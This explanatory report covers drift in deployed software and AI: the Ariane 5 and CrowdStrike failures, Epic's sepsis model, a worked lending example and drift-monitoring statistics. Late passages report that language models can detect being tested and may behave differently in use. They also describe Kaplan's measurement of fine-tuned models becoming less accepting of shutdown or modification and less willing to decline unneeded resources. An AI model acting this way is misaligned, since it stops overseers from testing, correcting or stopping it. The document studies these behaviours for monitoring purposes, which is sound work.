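The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had protected four of seven vulnerable numbers against this kind of error but left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. The software still gave the same outputs for the same inputs, but the inputs had moved outside the range it could handle, which is an extreme case of covariate shift.

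In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled many customers' computers at once. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch that had existed since February. A template for detecting attacks defined 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases, and the first updates sent to customers, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July 19 update required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, which crashed the computer.

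CrowdStrike classifies such updates as configuration data, not code. A supplier of ordinary software can therefore change how its customers' computers behave without releasing a new program, much as an AI supplier can change a model's behaviour by editing its system prompt.

A contrast between stable software and unstable AI is too simple, because ordinary software can also fail quickly and expensively. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

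### Six properties compared

AI systems still differ from ordinary programs in ways that affect how people notice and correct a change. The table shows typical cases, and every column has exceptions.

| Property | Ordinary program | Fixed predictive model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written specification defines failure | Largely | For error rates, not single cases | For some tasks |
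| An error shows itself | Often | Seldom before the outcome arrives | Seldom, because wrong answers can read well |
| The same input gives the same output | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| A change stays local | With good design | Not after retraining | Rarely |
| Someone can find and patch the fault | Usually | Outside the weights | Outside the weights, with more places to search |
| Old tests cover the new version | For unchanged parts | Only after a full rerun | Partly, even after a rerun |

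Musa and Ackerman count a run as a failure when its output does not conform to the requirements. A loan contract determines the correct repayment schedule to the cent, but no document determines whether a particular applicant will repay. Two applicants with identical inputs can have different outcomes, so even the best possible model will misjudge some people, and one error does not prove the model faulty. The lender can only specify a maximum error rate, such as 3%. Sculley and colleagues observe that developers need machine learning precisely when they cannot write the desired behaviour as rules. But a written specification also covers only the conditions its writers included, as Ariane 5 showed.

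Both accidents are famous partly because they were impossible to overlook. The lender's scheduling bug is harder to notice because it produces a plausible but wrong figure. Even so, a clerk could check that figure against the contract the same day, whereas a loan's outcome may not be known for years. Several of the faults in Claude were also hard-to-notice bugs in the ordinary software around the model.

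The third property separates language models from the other two columns. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, writes that traditional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and clear correct answers, and that machine learning violates both assumptions. This is too broad for a model like the lender's, which normally gives an applicant the same score every time if its weights are fixed, so a tester can repeat any result. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the tester has to compare how often each kind of response occurs.

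Because CrowdStrike's engineers could read the faulty code, they were able to develop a check on the day of the crash that compares the number of inputs a template defines with the number it receives. The check confirmed that no other template had the same mismatch. By July 29, about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were online again. The lender could similarly correct its scheduling program and eliminate all 206 errors, but it has no comparable check for its screening model. Retraining on more self-employed applicants might lower the 10% error rate, but it would not reveal which other groups the model misjudges for similar reasons.

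Old tests can miss new faults in any kind of software, as CrowdStrike's 12 test cases did. But in a well-divided program, a programmer who changes one part can rely on earlier tests of unchanged parts that don't depend on it. Retraining a model, by contrast, can change its answer to any question, as happened with GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions.

### Changing anything changes everything

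Sculley and colleagues at Google summarise the difficulty of making local changes as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training combines all the inputs, so changing one can alter how the model uses the others.

Suppose part of the lender's model estimates an applicant's monthly income from two inputs, the salary on a payslip and the deposits into a bank account. For past borrowers, both figures equalled the true income, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. A common training method prefers the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which gives

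estimated income = 0.5 × salary + 0.5 × deposits.

Then the company that supplies the bank data makes an error that cuts its deposit figures to 60% of the true amounts. For an applicant who earns $4,000 a month, the model now estimates $2,000 + $1,200 = $3,200, which is 20% too low. The payslip alone would have given the right answer, but the model cannot detect which input is wrong.

If the lender retrains the model on the faulty data, it gets

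estimated income = 0.74 × salary + 0.44 × deposits.

The estimate is $4,000 again, but the weight on salary has risen by nearly half even though nothing about salaries has changed. An applicant who overstates their salary by $1,000 now adds about $740 to the estimate, up from $500, so an earlier test of how much a forged payslip could raise the estimate is out of date. If the data company later corrects its mistake without telling anyone, the estimate rises to about $4,700, which is 18% too high, because the model has learned to compensate for the error. Sculley and colleagues warn of this kind of silent improvement.

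The principle also applies to the choice of training data and training settings. "Everything" is an exaggeration, however, because in a simple linear model, changing one input does not affect the weights of unrelated inputs. Sculley and colleagues answer that no inputs are ever really independent, which is plausible for facts about a person's finances. While the weights stay fixed, an error in the deposits enters this formula only through their own weight, but retraining spreads its effect to other weights.

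Programmers can limit how far changes spread through ordinary software by using information hiding, which means confining whatever is likely to change to a small part of the code. If the lender's program read the payslip first and used deposits only when there was none, the data company's mistake would affect only applicants without payslips. Parnas complained that he rarely saw software designed this way, so changes spread through much ordinary code too. But Sculley and colleagues point out that standard tools can identify which parts of a program depend on which others, while similar tools for data are far less common. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of an input and using it until someone has checked the new version, though this means working with older data.

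### A difference in kind or in degree?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls the risks of AI systems "in many ways unique" compared with those of traditional software. In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch argue more strongly that the risks differ in kind. They write that generative AI can change behaviour without warning, and that small errors by agents can cascade through a chain of actions, which makes the root cause extremely hard to trace. They add that these failures, unlike software bugs, come from within the system, and that AI can fail while doing exactly what its designers intended.

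That last point also applies to ordinary software. Ariane 5's guidance units shut down because their specification required them to stop after any such error. Schneider and Szpruch also describe the risks of older predictive AI as relatively stable and easy to quantify. That does not hold as a general rule, because results varied widely in the hospital studies. In their article, they argue for new forms of insurance and report no measurements of their own.

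The opposing view, that AI and ordinary software differ only in degree, fits fixed predictive models well. When the lender multiplies each group's error rate by its new share of applicants, it is using an operational profile. It can also keep old versions, freeze inputs and release a new model to a few branches first, which are all established ways to control software changes. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its outage and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

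Concept shift is harder to fit into this scheme. When a tax rate changes, the government publishes the new rate and the date, and a programmer knows which line to edit. When salaried borrowers become less reliable, the lender finds out from later defaults, so it has to keep measuring outcomes. A till operator does not normally need to do this to know the correct tax. The measurement is substantial extra work, but it uses statistics that lenders already use.

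The older methods work less well for language-model agents, though the variety of the agents' inputs is not the main reason. Ordinary programs can also have far too many possible inputs to test, so Musa and Ackerman sampled runs in proportion to real use. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n successful independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 independent, representative runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This works for an agent too, even if its answers vary at random, provided that the tester can tell a good answer from a bad one.

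But the calculation assumes that the system stays the same from the first run to the last. An agent that writes notes to itself can be a different system by the thousandth run. Musa and Ackerman do have a formula for software that changes during testing:

failure rate = λ₀ × exp(−λ₀τ/ν₀),

where λ₀ is the initial failure rate, τ is the running time and ν₀ is the total number of failures the software would eventually produce. In their example, testers observed 98 failures, and the estimated rate fell from about 13 per hour of computing time to 0.85. The formula assumes that the pattern of use stays the same and that programmers try to correct the fault behind each failure, so the rate can only fall. An agent's notes can push it the other way, as they did when GPT-5.4 kept rewriting its lessons about visual puzzles.

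Long tasks magnify small changes in accuracy. If an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task, gets each one right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes 61% of its tasks (0.99⁵⁰). If its accuracy per step slips to 98%, it finishes 36%. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary programs with many parts in sequence, and agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so cascading errors alone do not make agents a new kind of risk.

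Rao and colleagues note that software teams were already converging on DevOps, a set of practices that includes automated testing and monitoring, by 2008, and that similar tools for traditional machine learning followed. They add that these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require. The size of this gap depends partly on the operator. If an operator runs an agent on fixed weights, keeps its instructions constant, clears its memory after each task and can check its results automatically, the agent is close to a conventional program with random outputs, and the operator can estimate its failure rate by sampling. The sampled failure rate may apply to a system that is no longer in use when the supplier can alter the model, the agent keeps its notes between tasks and people have to judge each answer.

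## Why does an assessment made at deployment go out of date?

The lender's certifier found that the model's 2.8% error rate met the lender's standard. That finding applied to one version of the model, with particular settings, in a particular use, on a particular mix of applicants. The assessment loses some of its support when any of these conditions, or the standard itself, changes.

| Condition | In the lender's assessment | A possible change | What survives of the old test |
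|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The weights tested at launch | The lender retrains the model | The test cases, which the lender can run again |
| Settings | Pass anyone with a predicted risk of up to 10% | The cut-off rises to 12% | The ranking of applicants |
| Inputs | 90% salaried, 10% self-employed | The self-employed share rises to 40% | The error rate for each group |
| Use | Screening new applicants | Setting credit limits for existing customers | Very little |
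| Standard | At most 3% errors | The limit falls to 2% | Every measurement, but not the pass |

An operator who knows which condition has changed can keep some of the old evidence and retest only what the change affects, but operators often don't know. Zhou treats instability under change as a separate risk for language-model features in regulated software, because a product can change without edits to its own code, and the validation on file then describes an earlier system.

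### What the margin of error covers

Suppose the certifier tested the model on 1,000 past applications, 900 from salaried people and 100 from self-employed people, and found 28 errors. The usual 95% interval is

0.028 ± 1.96 × √(0.028 × 0.972 / 1,000),

or about 1.8% to 3.8%. If many testers each drew 1,000 cases from the same population, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true error rate. The interval allows for luck in drawing the sample and for nothing else.

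Once the self-employed share reaches 40%, the error rate is 5.2%, well outside the interval. The interval described the earlier population of applicants, which has since changed, so the gap is not due to bad luck or a mistake by the certifier. A bigger test would not have helped. With 10,000 cases and the same error rate, the interval would have been 2.5% to 3.1%, a more precise estimate for the old applicants but even further from 5.2%.

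The model's true error rate could also have been above the lender's 3% limit on the day it passed, because the interval reaches 3.8%. By the same formula, the whole interval would have been below 3% only if the certifier had found 21 errors or fewer.

The old test is still partly useful after the mix of applicants changes. It found 18 errors among the 900 salaried applicants (2%) and ten among the 100 self-employed ones (10%), so the lender can reweight these rates to the new mix and estimate an overall error rate of 5.2% without a new test. But the interval around this estimate runs from 2.8% to 7.6%, because the estimate now depends heavily on the ten errors among self-employed applicants. Reweighting also assumes that each group's error rate has stayed the same. If layoffs had made salaried applicants harder to judge without changing the mix, reweighting would still give 2.8%, when the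 true rate was 5.5%.

### A sepsis model that did not fit the hospital

An assessment can also be wrong for a site from the first day, which is easy to mistake for drift. The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

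Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records from 2018 and 2019, covering more than 38,000 stays by nearly 28,000 patients. They found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. After an alert, the chance that the patient had or would develop sepsis during the stay was 12%. These figures imply that about 7% of all stays involved sepsis, so an alert less than doubled the baseline odds.

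Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and did not count an alert as a success if a clinician had already acted. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. The same weights can have an AUC of 0.8 for one definition of success and 0.63 for another, and a hospital that wants early warnings needs the second figure.

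In a later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model was no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before a patient's treatment or medical tests. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a high score could partly reflect a suspicion that the doctor already had.

Drift may have contributed to the poor result, because the training data were three to six years older than the records in the Michigan test. But the test covered a single period, so it cannot show that the model had ever worked better there. The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals, with published AUCs for this first version ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability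 to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals that looked for the reasons, which appear to include sicker patients and different background rates of sepsis.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends running a model silently at first in any new clinical setting, with its scores hidden from clinicians. If the model performs poorly in this trial, the supplier's assessment never fitted the hospital. If it performs well in the trial but worse later, the assessment has gone out of date.

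### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the problem to dataset shift. Covid-19 brought in many patients whose fever did not come from a bacterial infection, so a fever became a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, a change known as concept shift.

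Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared two weeks in each system, one three weeks before its first Covid-19 case and one three weeks after.

| Daily figure, all 24 hospitals | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
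| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the only change had been the absence of 3,525 patients who would not have triggered an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts and the share would have risen to 14%. The further rise to 21% needs another explanation, such as the arrival of seriously ill Covid-19 patients.

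Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have correctly identified patients in danger. Even so, the hospital could no longer rely on its earlier experience with the model to predict how many alerts its nurses would have to handle or to judge what an alert meant. Michigan's decision to stop the alerts was reasonable even without proof that the AUC had fallen.

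### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system trains it on its own past patients. Epic also switched to an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which doctors from leading healthcare organisations helped it choose, according to a spokesperson in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

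Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms remained common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. That cut-off was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more cases than it expected.

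Because the model improved, criticism of it can go out of date too. The first version's AUC of 0.63 is no evidence against a hospital that runs the second, though it is still relevant to the more than 100 organisations that were using the first in August 2025. Each health system also trains its own copy, so "version 2" has different weights in each place, and a good result at Emory does not validate the copy in Oregon.

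Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran its copy of the sepsis model silently for five and a half months in 2024. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for three standard definitions of sepsis, on the same patients and with the same weights. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC also varied by where the model was used, from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

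The second version seems to depend less on what doctors have already done, but the evidence is mixed. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The team found no drift during the study, which is mildly reassuring, but the study ran from March to August and so missed most of the respiratory infection season.

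### Conditions that tests leave out

A sound test can still leave out some of the conditions in which a system will be used. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

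Assessments also often leave out the people around a system. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, points out that a model can pass tests on its developer's data and elsewhere but still fail in use because staff grow tired of alerts or defer to the model when their own judgement was right. For AI agents, checking only the final answer may not be enough. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warn that an agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty method that may fail the next time.

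Some language models can also detect when they are being tested. Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Repeating the test would not settle the matter, because the models could detect it again from the same signs.

### When to test again

There are three main ways to decide when to repeat an assessment: give it an expiry date, repeat it after certain events, or keep assessing all the time. An expiry date has the advantage that nobody needs to notice a problem first. Its cost is easy to work out if drift is steady. Let C be the cost of an assessment and the repair that follows it, T the number of years between assessments, and r the amount by which the yearly cost of errors grows each year. The average yearly cost is then

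C/T + rT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/r).

If the lender's self-employed share grows from 10% to 40% over five years, the error rate rises by 0.48 points a year. Each year the lender makes 48 more errors than the year before, which cost it another $24,000. If an assessment and repair together cost $12,000 and bring the error rate back to 2.8%, the cheapest schedule is once a year, at an average of $24,000 a year for the assessment, the repair and the added errors. Assessing every six months or every two years would cost $30,000 a year.

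A fixed date for reassessment works badly when changes are sudden. If an advertising campaign brings the self-employed share to 40% just after the yearly assessment, the lender makes 240 extra errors, costing $120,000, before the next assessment. If the marketing department tells the people responsible for the model about the campaign, and they correct the problem within a month, the extra errors cost about $10,000.

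Finlayson and colleagues give hospitals a checklist of events after which they should reassess a model. The events are grouped into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Most have an equivalent at the lender. Zhou adds changes to the AI system itself.

| Kind of event | In a hospital | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A new scanner, laboratory test or update to the record software | The company that supplies bank data changes its format |
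| Population and setting | A merger with rural practices, or a new disease | An advertising campaign, or the closure of a large employer |
| Behaviour | New payment rules that affect which diagnoses doctors record | Applicants learn which answers improve their score |
| The AI system | A new model version, prompt or document collection | The supplier retires the version in use |

Testing after events takes little work in quiet periods, but it depends on someone recognising the event and telling others. Routine updates to a hospital's record software, for example, can unintentionally change the definition of a variable. Gradual changes, such as layoffs spread over many small firms, may never produce an event. At Michigan, nurses provided the useful signal, which is why Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make it easy for staff to report doubts about a model.

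Badagi and colleagues favour continuous assessment, with an automatic evaluation after every change to the code, model or prompt. They would also run it between changes, because a supplier may update a hosted model without telling anyone. They consider weeks of consistently good results much stronger evidence than one good result. This approach suits a language-model product whose answers a program can grade within minutes. But a fixed set of test questions can reveal only changes in the system. The scores will stay high even if the customers change, so the operator has to keep adding recent cases.

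Continuous assessment is also the most expensive of the three, especially when people must judge the results. Participants in the NIST workshops said organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and singled out agents that work on long tasks. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a field study. The lender also has to wait for outcomes. Until borrowers repay or default, it can only reweight old results or watch for changes in its applicants, using the statistical methods that monitoring relies on.

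Rao and colleagues still list how often to re-evaluate a deployed model as an open question. Participants asked whether the timing should depend on dates, events or both, and whether "continuous" literally means continuous. The report also lists two questions from earlier literature: what should trigger a re-evaluation, and when an operator may stop. The participants had no agreed baselines or thresholds for how far performance may move before someone has to act.

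There may be no general answer yet because the best interval depends on the cost of each error and the rate of decay, as in the formula for the lender, and both differ between systems. The AUC of the Romanian hospital's model fell over a hundred times as fast as the AUC of the Hong Kong models. If the cost of errors rose in proportion, and assessments cost the same, the best interval in Romania would be less than a tenth as long. Neither hospital could have known its rate of decay at launch, so the operator has to guess the first expiry date and can correct it after the second assessment.

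## How can drift be detected, and what do monitors miss?

An operator that monitors a system may learn that an assessment is out of date before the next one is due. A monitor can track the system's inputs, outputs, labelled results (cases whose correct answer has become known) or answers to a fixed set of test questions, called probes. Each reveals only some kinds of drift. The table covers three events at the lender. The last event assumes that the lender uses a hosted model.

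| What the lender tracks | When the data arrive | A campaign attracts freelancers | Layoffs make salaried applicants harder to judge | The supplier replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Outputs | At once | Usually visible | Not visible | Often visible |
| Labelled results | After a year or more | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Answers to probes | At once | Not visible | Not visible | Often visible |

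Only the labelled results can show all three events, and they arrive last. Most monitoring methods are attempts to get by without them.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Guan and colleagues review many tests that compare recent inputs with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a single numerical input, such as income. For every income v, the lender works out the share of old applicants who earn v or less, F_old(v), and the same share of new applicants, F_new(v). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

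D = max |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|.

If n old and m new applicants come from the same distribution, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time. When the lender compares a week's 200 applications with a year's 10,000, a gap must reach about 10 percentage points to trigger an alarm. When it compares two full years, a gap of 2 points is enough, though such a small change in incomes would rarely matter. The result depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the change, and it does not measure how much damage the change does. In Ozechi's fraud data, more than half the inputs changed significantly, but one detector's AUC did not fall significantly.

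The test can detect a harmful change only if it alters the distribution of the input being examined. It misses the layoffs because they leave the application forms looking the same. It also misses changes that affect only how inputs are combined. Suppose half the applicants have high incomes and half have large debts. If the debts used to belong to the high earners and now belong to the low earners, neither distribution has changed, but the loans have become much riskier.

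An operator can look for changes in combinations of input features by training a second model to tell old cases from new ones. An AUC close to 0.5 means the second model does little better than chance, so the test has detected no difference. Guan and colleagues cite a study of an AI system for diabetic eye disease in which this method outperformed traditional tests but needed more data.

### The population stability index

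Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The analyst sorts applicants into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

A group adds to the index whether its share rises or falls. A value above 0.25 is an alarm by the usual rule of thumb.

After the lender's advertising campaign, the salaried share falls from 90% to 60% and the self-employed share rises from 10% to 40%. The index is

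(0.6 − 0.9) × ln(0.6/0.9) + (0.4 − 0.1) × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54,

more than twice the alarm level. After the layoffs the shares are still 90% and 10%, so the index is exactly zero, even though the layoffs cause slightly more errors (550 a year, against 520 after the campaign).

A high value doesn't always indicate harm either. If freelancers fell to 0.5% of applicants, the index would be 0.29, but the model's error rate would drop from 2.8% to 2.0%. If their share rose to 25%, the error rate would rise to 4.0%, but the index would be only 0.16. Small samples also add noise. With ten groups and 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.1.

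Whether drift triggers an alarm can depend on the baseline. Suppose the self-employed share grows by six points a year for five years, from 10% to 40%. A lender that always compares with the launch year gets an alarm after a little over three years, when the error rate has reached 4.3%. A lender that compares each year with the one before gets no alarm, because the value never rises much above 0.03, although its error rate nearly doubles over the five years.

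### Outputs, and estimates of accuracy without labels

The lender could also track its model's outputs, such as the share of applicants it rejects. Such a measure combines many inputs into one number and gives more weight to those the model relies on. The count of sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic is another example.

But a fixed model's output distribution changes only if its inputs change, so this method also misses the effect of the layoffs. Some monitors track the model's confidence in its answers. Guan and colleagues warn that this works less well for poorly calibrated models, and poor calibration is one of the most common results of drift.

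Importance weighting goes further and estimates the error rate itself. It takes old test cases with known results and gives more weight to those that have become more common:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

estimated error = (1/n) × Σ w(x) × error,

where the sum runs over the n old cases and the error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With only two groups, this is the reweighting that gave the lender an estimate of 5.2% from its old test. The weights after the campaign are 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for salaried applicants and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for self-employed ones. With dozens of inputs instead of one, the ratio w(x) is much harder to estimate.

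Importance weighting assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), has not changed, so it misses the effect of the layoffs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a technical fault can also break this assumption. It uses data from a music-streaming service and a model that predicts which users will cancel. In one simulation, users became less active. In another, a failed link between two data tables set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, though their listening had not changed. The records look similar in both cases, but users are more likely to cancel only in the first.

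The team compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which makes the opposite assumption, that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. The table shows how far each estimate of the model's F1 score was from the true value.

| Simulated event | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users become less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records disappear | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
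| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method helped only when its assumption held. When both events happened at once, an operator would have done better to assume nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose that operators log faults in their data pipelines and reproduce them on old labelled cases before estimating performance. In the researchers' tests, this generally improved the estimates, but it works only for faults that operators can find in their logs.

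### How many labelled cases an alarm needs

When outcomes arrive, the lender can simply count errors. It still needs enough of them to rule out bad luck. To tell an error rate p₁ from a lower rate p₀ with a one-sided test that has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change, it needs

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

labelled cases. For 2.8% and 5.2%, that is about 365. This treats the old rate of 2.8% as exactly right. If the lender had to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it would need about 820 cases in each.

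The lender receives 365 applications in two weeks, but a default may take a year to appear. By then the extra errors have cost $120,000. The lender could instead track missed payments in the first few months, if these have predicted later defaults well. Other industries face similar delays. Leest and colleagues mention fraud that a company confirms only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and cancellations that become clear only after a period of inactivity.

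Detecting small changes takes far more data. When the self-employed share grows by six percentage points a year, the error rate rises by only 0.48 percentage points in the first year, and detecting that rise would take about 7,700 labelled cases. This is more than three-quarters of the applications the lender receives in a year, and the lender never learns the outcomes of the people it rejects.

Frequent testing brings false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 2.6 false alarms a year when nothing has changed. If the lender tests 20 inputs separately every week, it can expect 52 a year. A 0.1% rate would produce about one false alarm in 19 years of weekly tests on a single measure, but the lender would then need about 840 labelled cases, instead of 365, to detect the rise to 5.2%.

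A sequential detector uses the data more efficiently because it does not start afresh each week. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method keeps a running total,

S = max(0, previous S + score of the latest case).

To detect a rise in the error rate from 2.8% to 5.2%, the lender gives each error a score of ln(5.2/2.8) = 0.62 and each correct decision a score of ln(94.8/97.2) = −0.025. If the alarm goes off when the running total, S, passes 4, seven errors in quick succession trigger it. False alarms then occur roughly once in 9,000 cases, or about once a year, and the method takes about 380 labelled cases on average to detect the rise.

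CUSUM assumes that the normal error rate is constant. If freelancers apply mostly before their tax bills are due, the total will climb at that time every year, and the lender may get an alarm about an old pattern. The scores also work best for one size of change. A rise to 3.5% would take about 2,000 cases to detect.

### Failures inside groups, and alarms with several causes

An overall error rate can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose the model's error rate on self-employed applicants doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 3.8%, and the lender needs about 1,870 labelled cases to detect the change. If it tracks errors among self-employed applicants separately, it needs only 69 labelled cases from that group, which it would get from about 690 applications. But it has to choose the right group in advance, and every extra group it tests adds false alarms.

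Even plentiful labels do not guarantee detection. Shoeibi and colleagues tested their own method on LendingClub's 2016 loans by changing some of the outcomes so that debt and credit scores had a new relation to default. They then measured how far a model trained on the altered loans beat the old model in AUC, and counted a change as detected if this gap was at least 0.05 larger than in the real data. Altering 1.5% of the outcomes raised the average gap by 0.006, altering 4.6% by 0.021, and altering 9.2% by 0.055. Only the largest change met this threshold, and it did so clearly for only one of the three types of model. All the models ranked borrowers rather poorly to begin with, which makes a subtle change in the ranking harder to detect.

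A monitor can correctly detect a change without identifying its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a shop whose records show a sudden drop in visits from younger customers. A campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix, a competitor's sale may have changed how young customers behave, or a fault may have corrupted the data. Each cause calls for a different response, but the statistical test flags all three in the same way. Engineers can identify the cause using information from outside the model, such as the marketing calendar and the error logs. In practice, much of this knowledge is in chat messages and personal notes. Without it, engineers set thresholds badly, get too many alarms and suffer from what the review calls "alert fatigue".

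### Kaplan's test for changes in a language model's behaviour

Operators can rarely check a language model's answer against a later outcome, as they can check a credit model's prediction against whether the borrower defaulted. They can instead ask the same questions before and after a change and compare the answers. But answers vary by chance, and the AI model that usually grades them also makes mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how large a change in behaviour must be for such a test to detect it.

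Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers directly. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested for self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources or access that its task does not require. A similar set tested whether the model accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. The models also received 35 harmful requests that they should refuse. A larger language model judged whether each answer was acceptable.

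Kaplan began with a null test, in which an unchanged model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two rounds is noise. Across 40 combinations of model version and setting, the rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve the test more than finding a better judge.

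Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. Kaplan compared these models with copies fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the content is harmless. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers about self-interest.

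| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with its reasoning on until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave far worse answers once at least 50% were harmful. The same was true of medical questions, where the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice in 2% of its replies with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Readings of that version's internal activity had also moved 71% of the way towards those of the version trained only on harmful answers.

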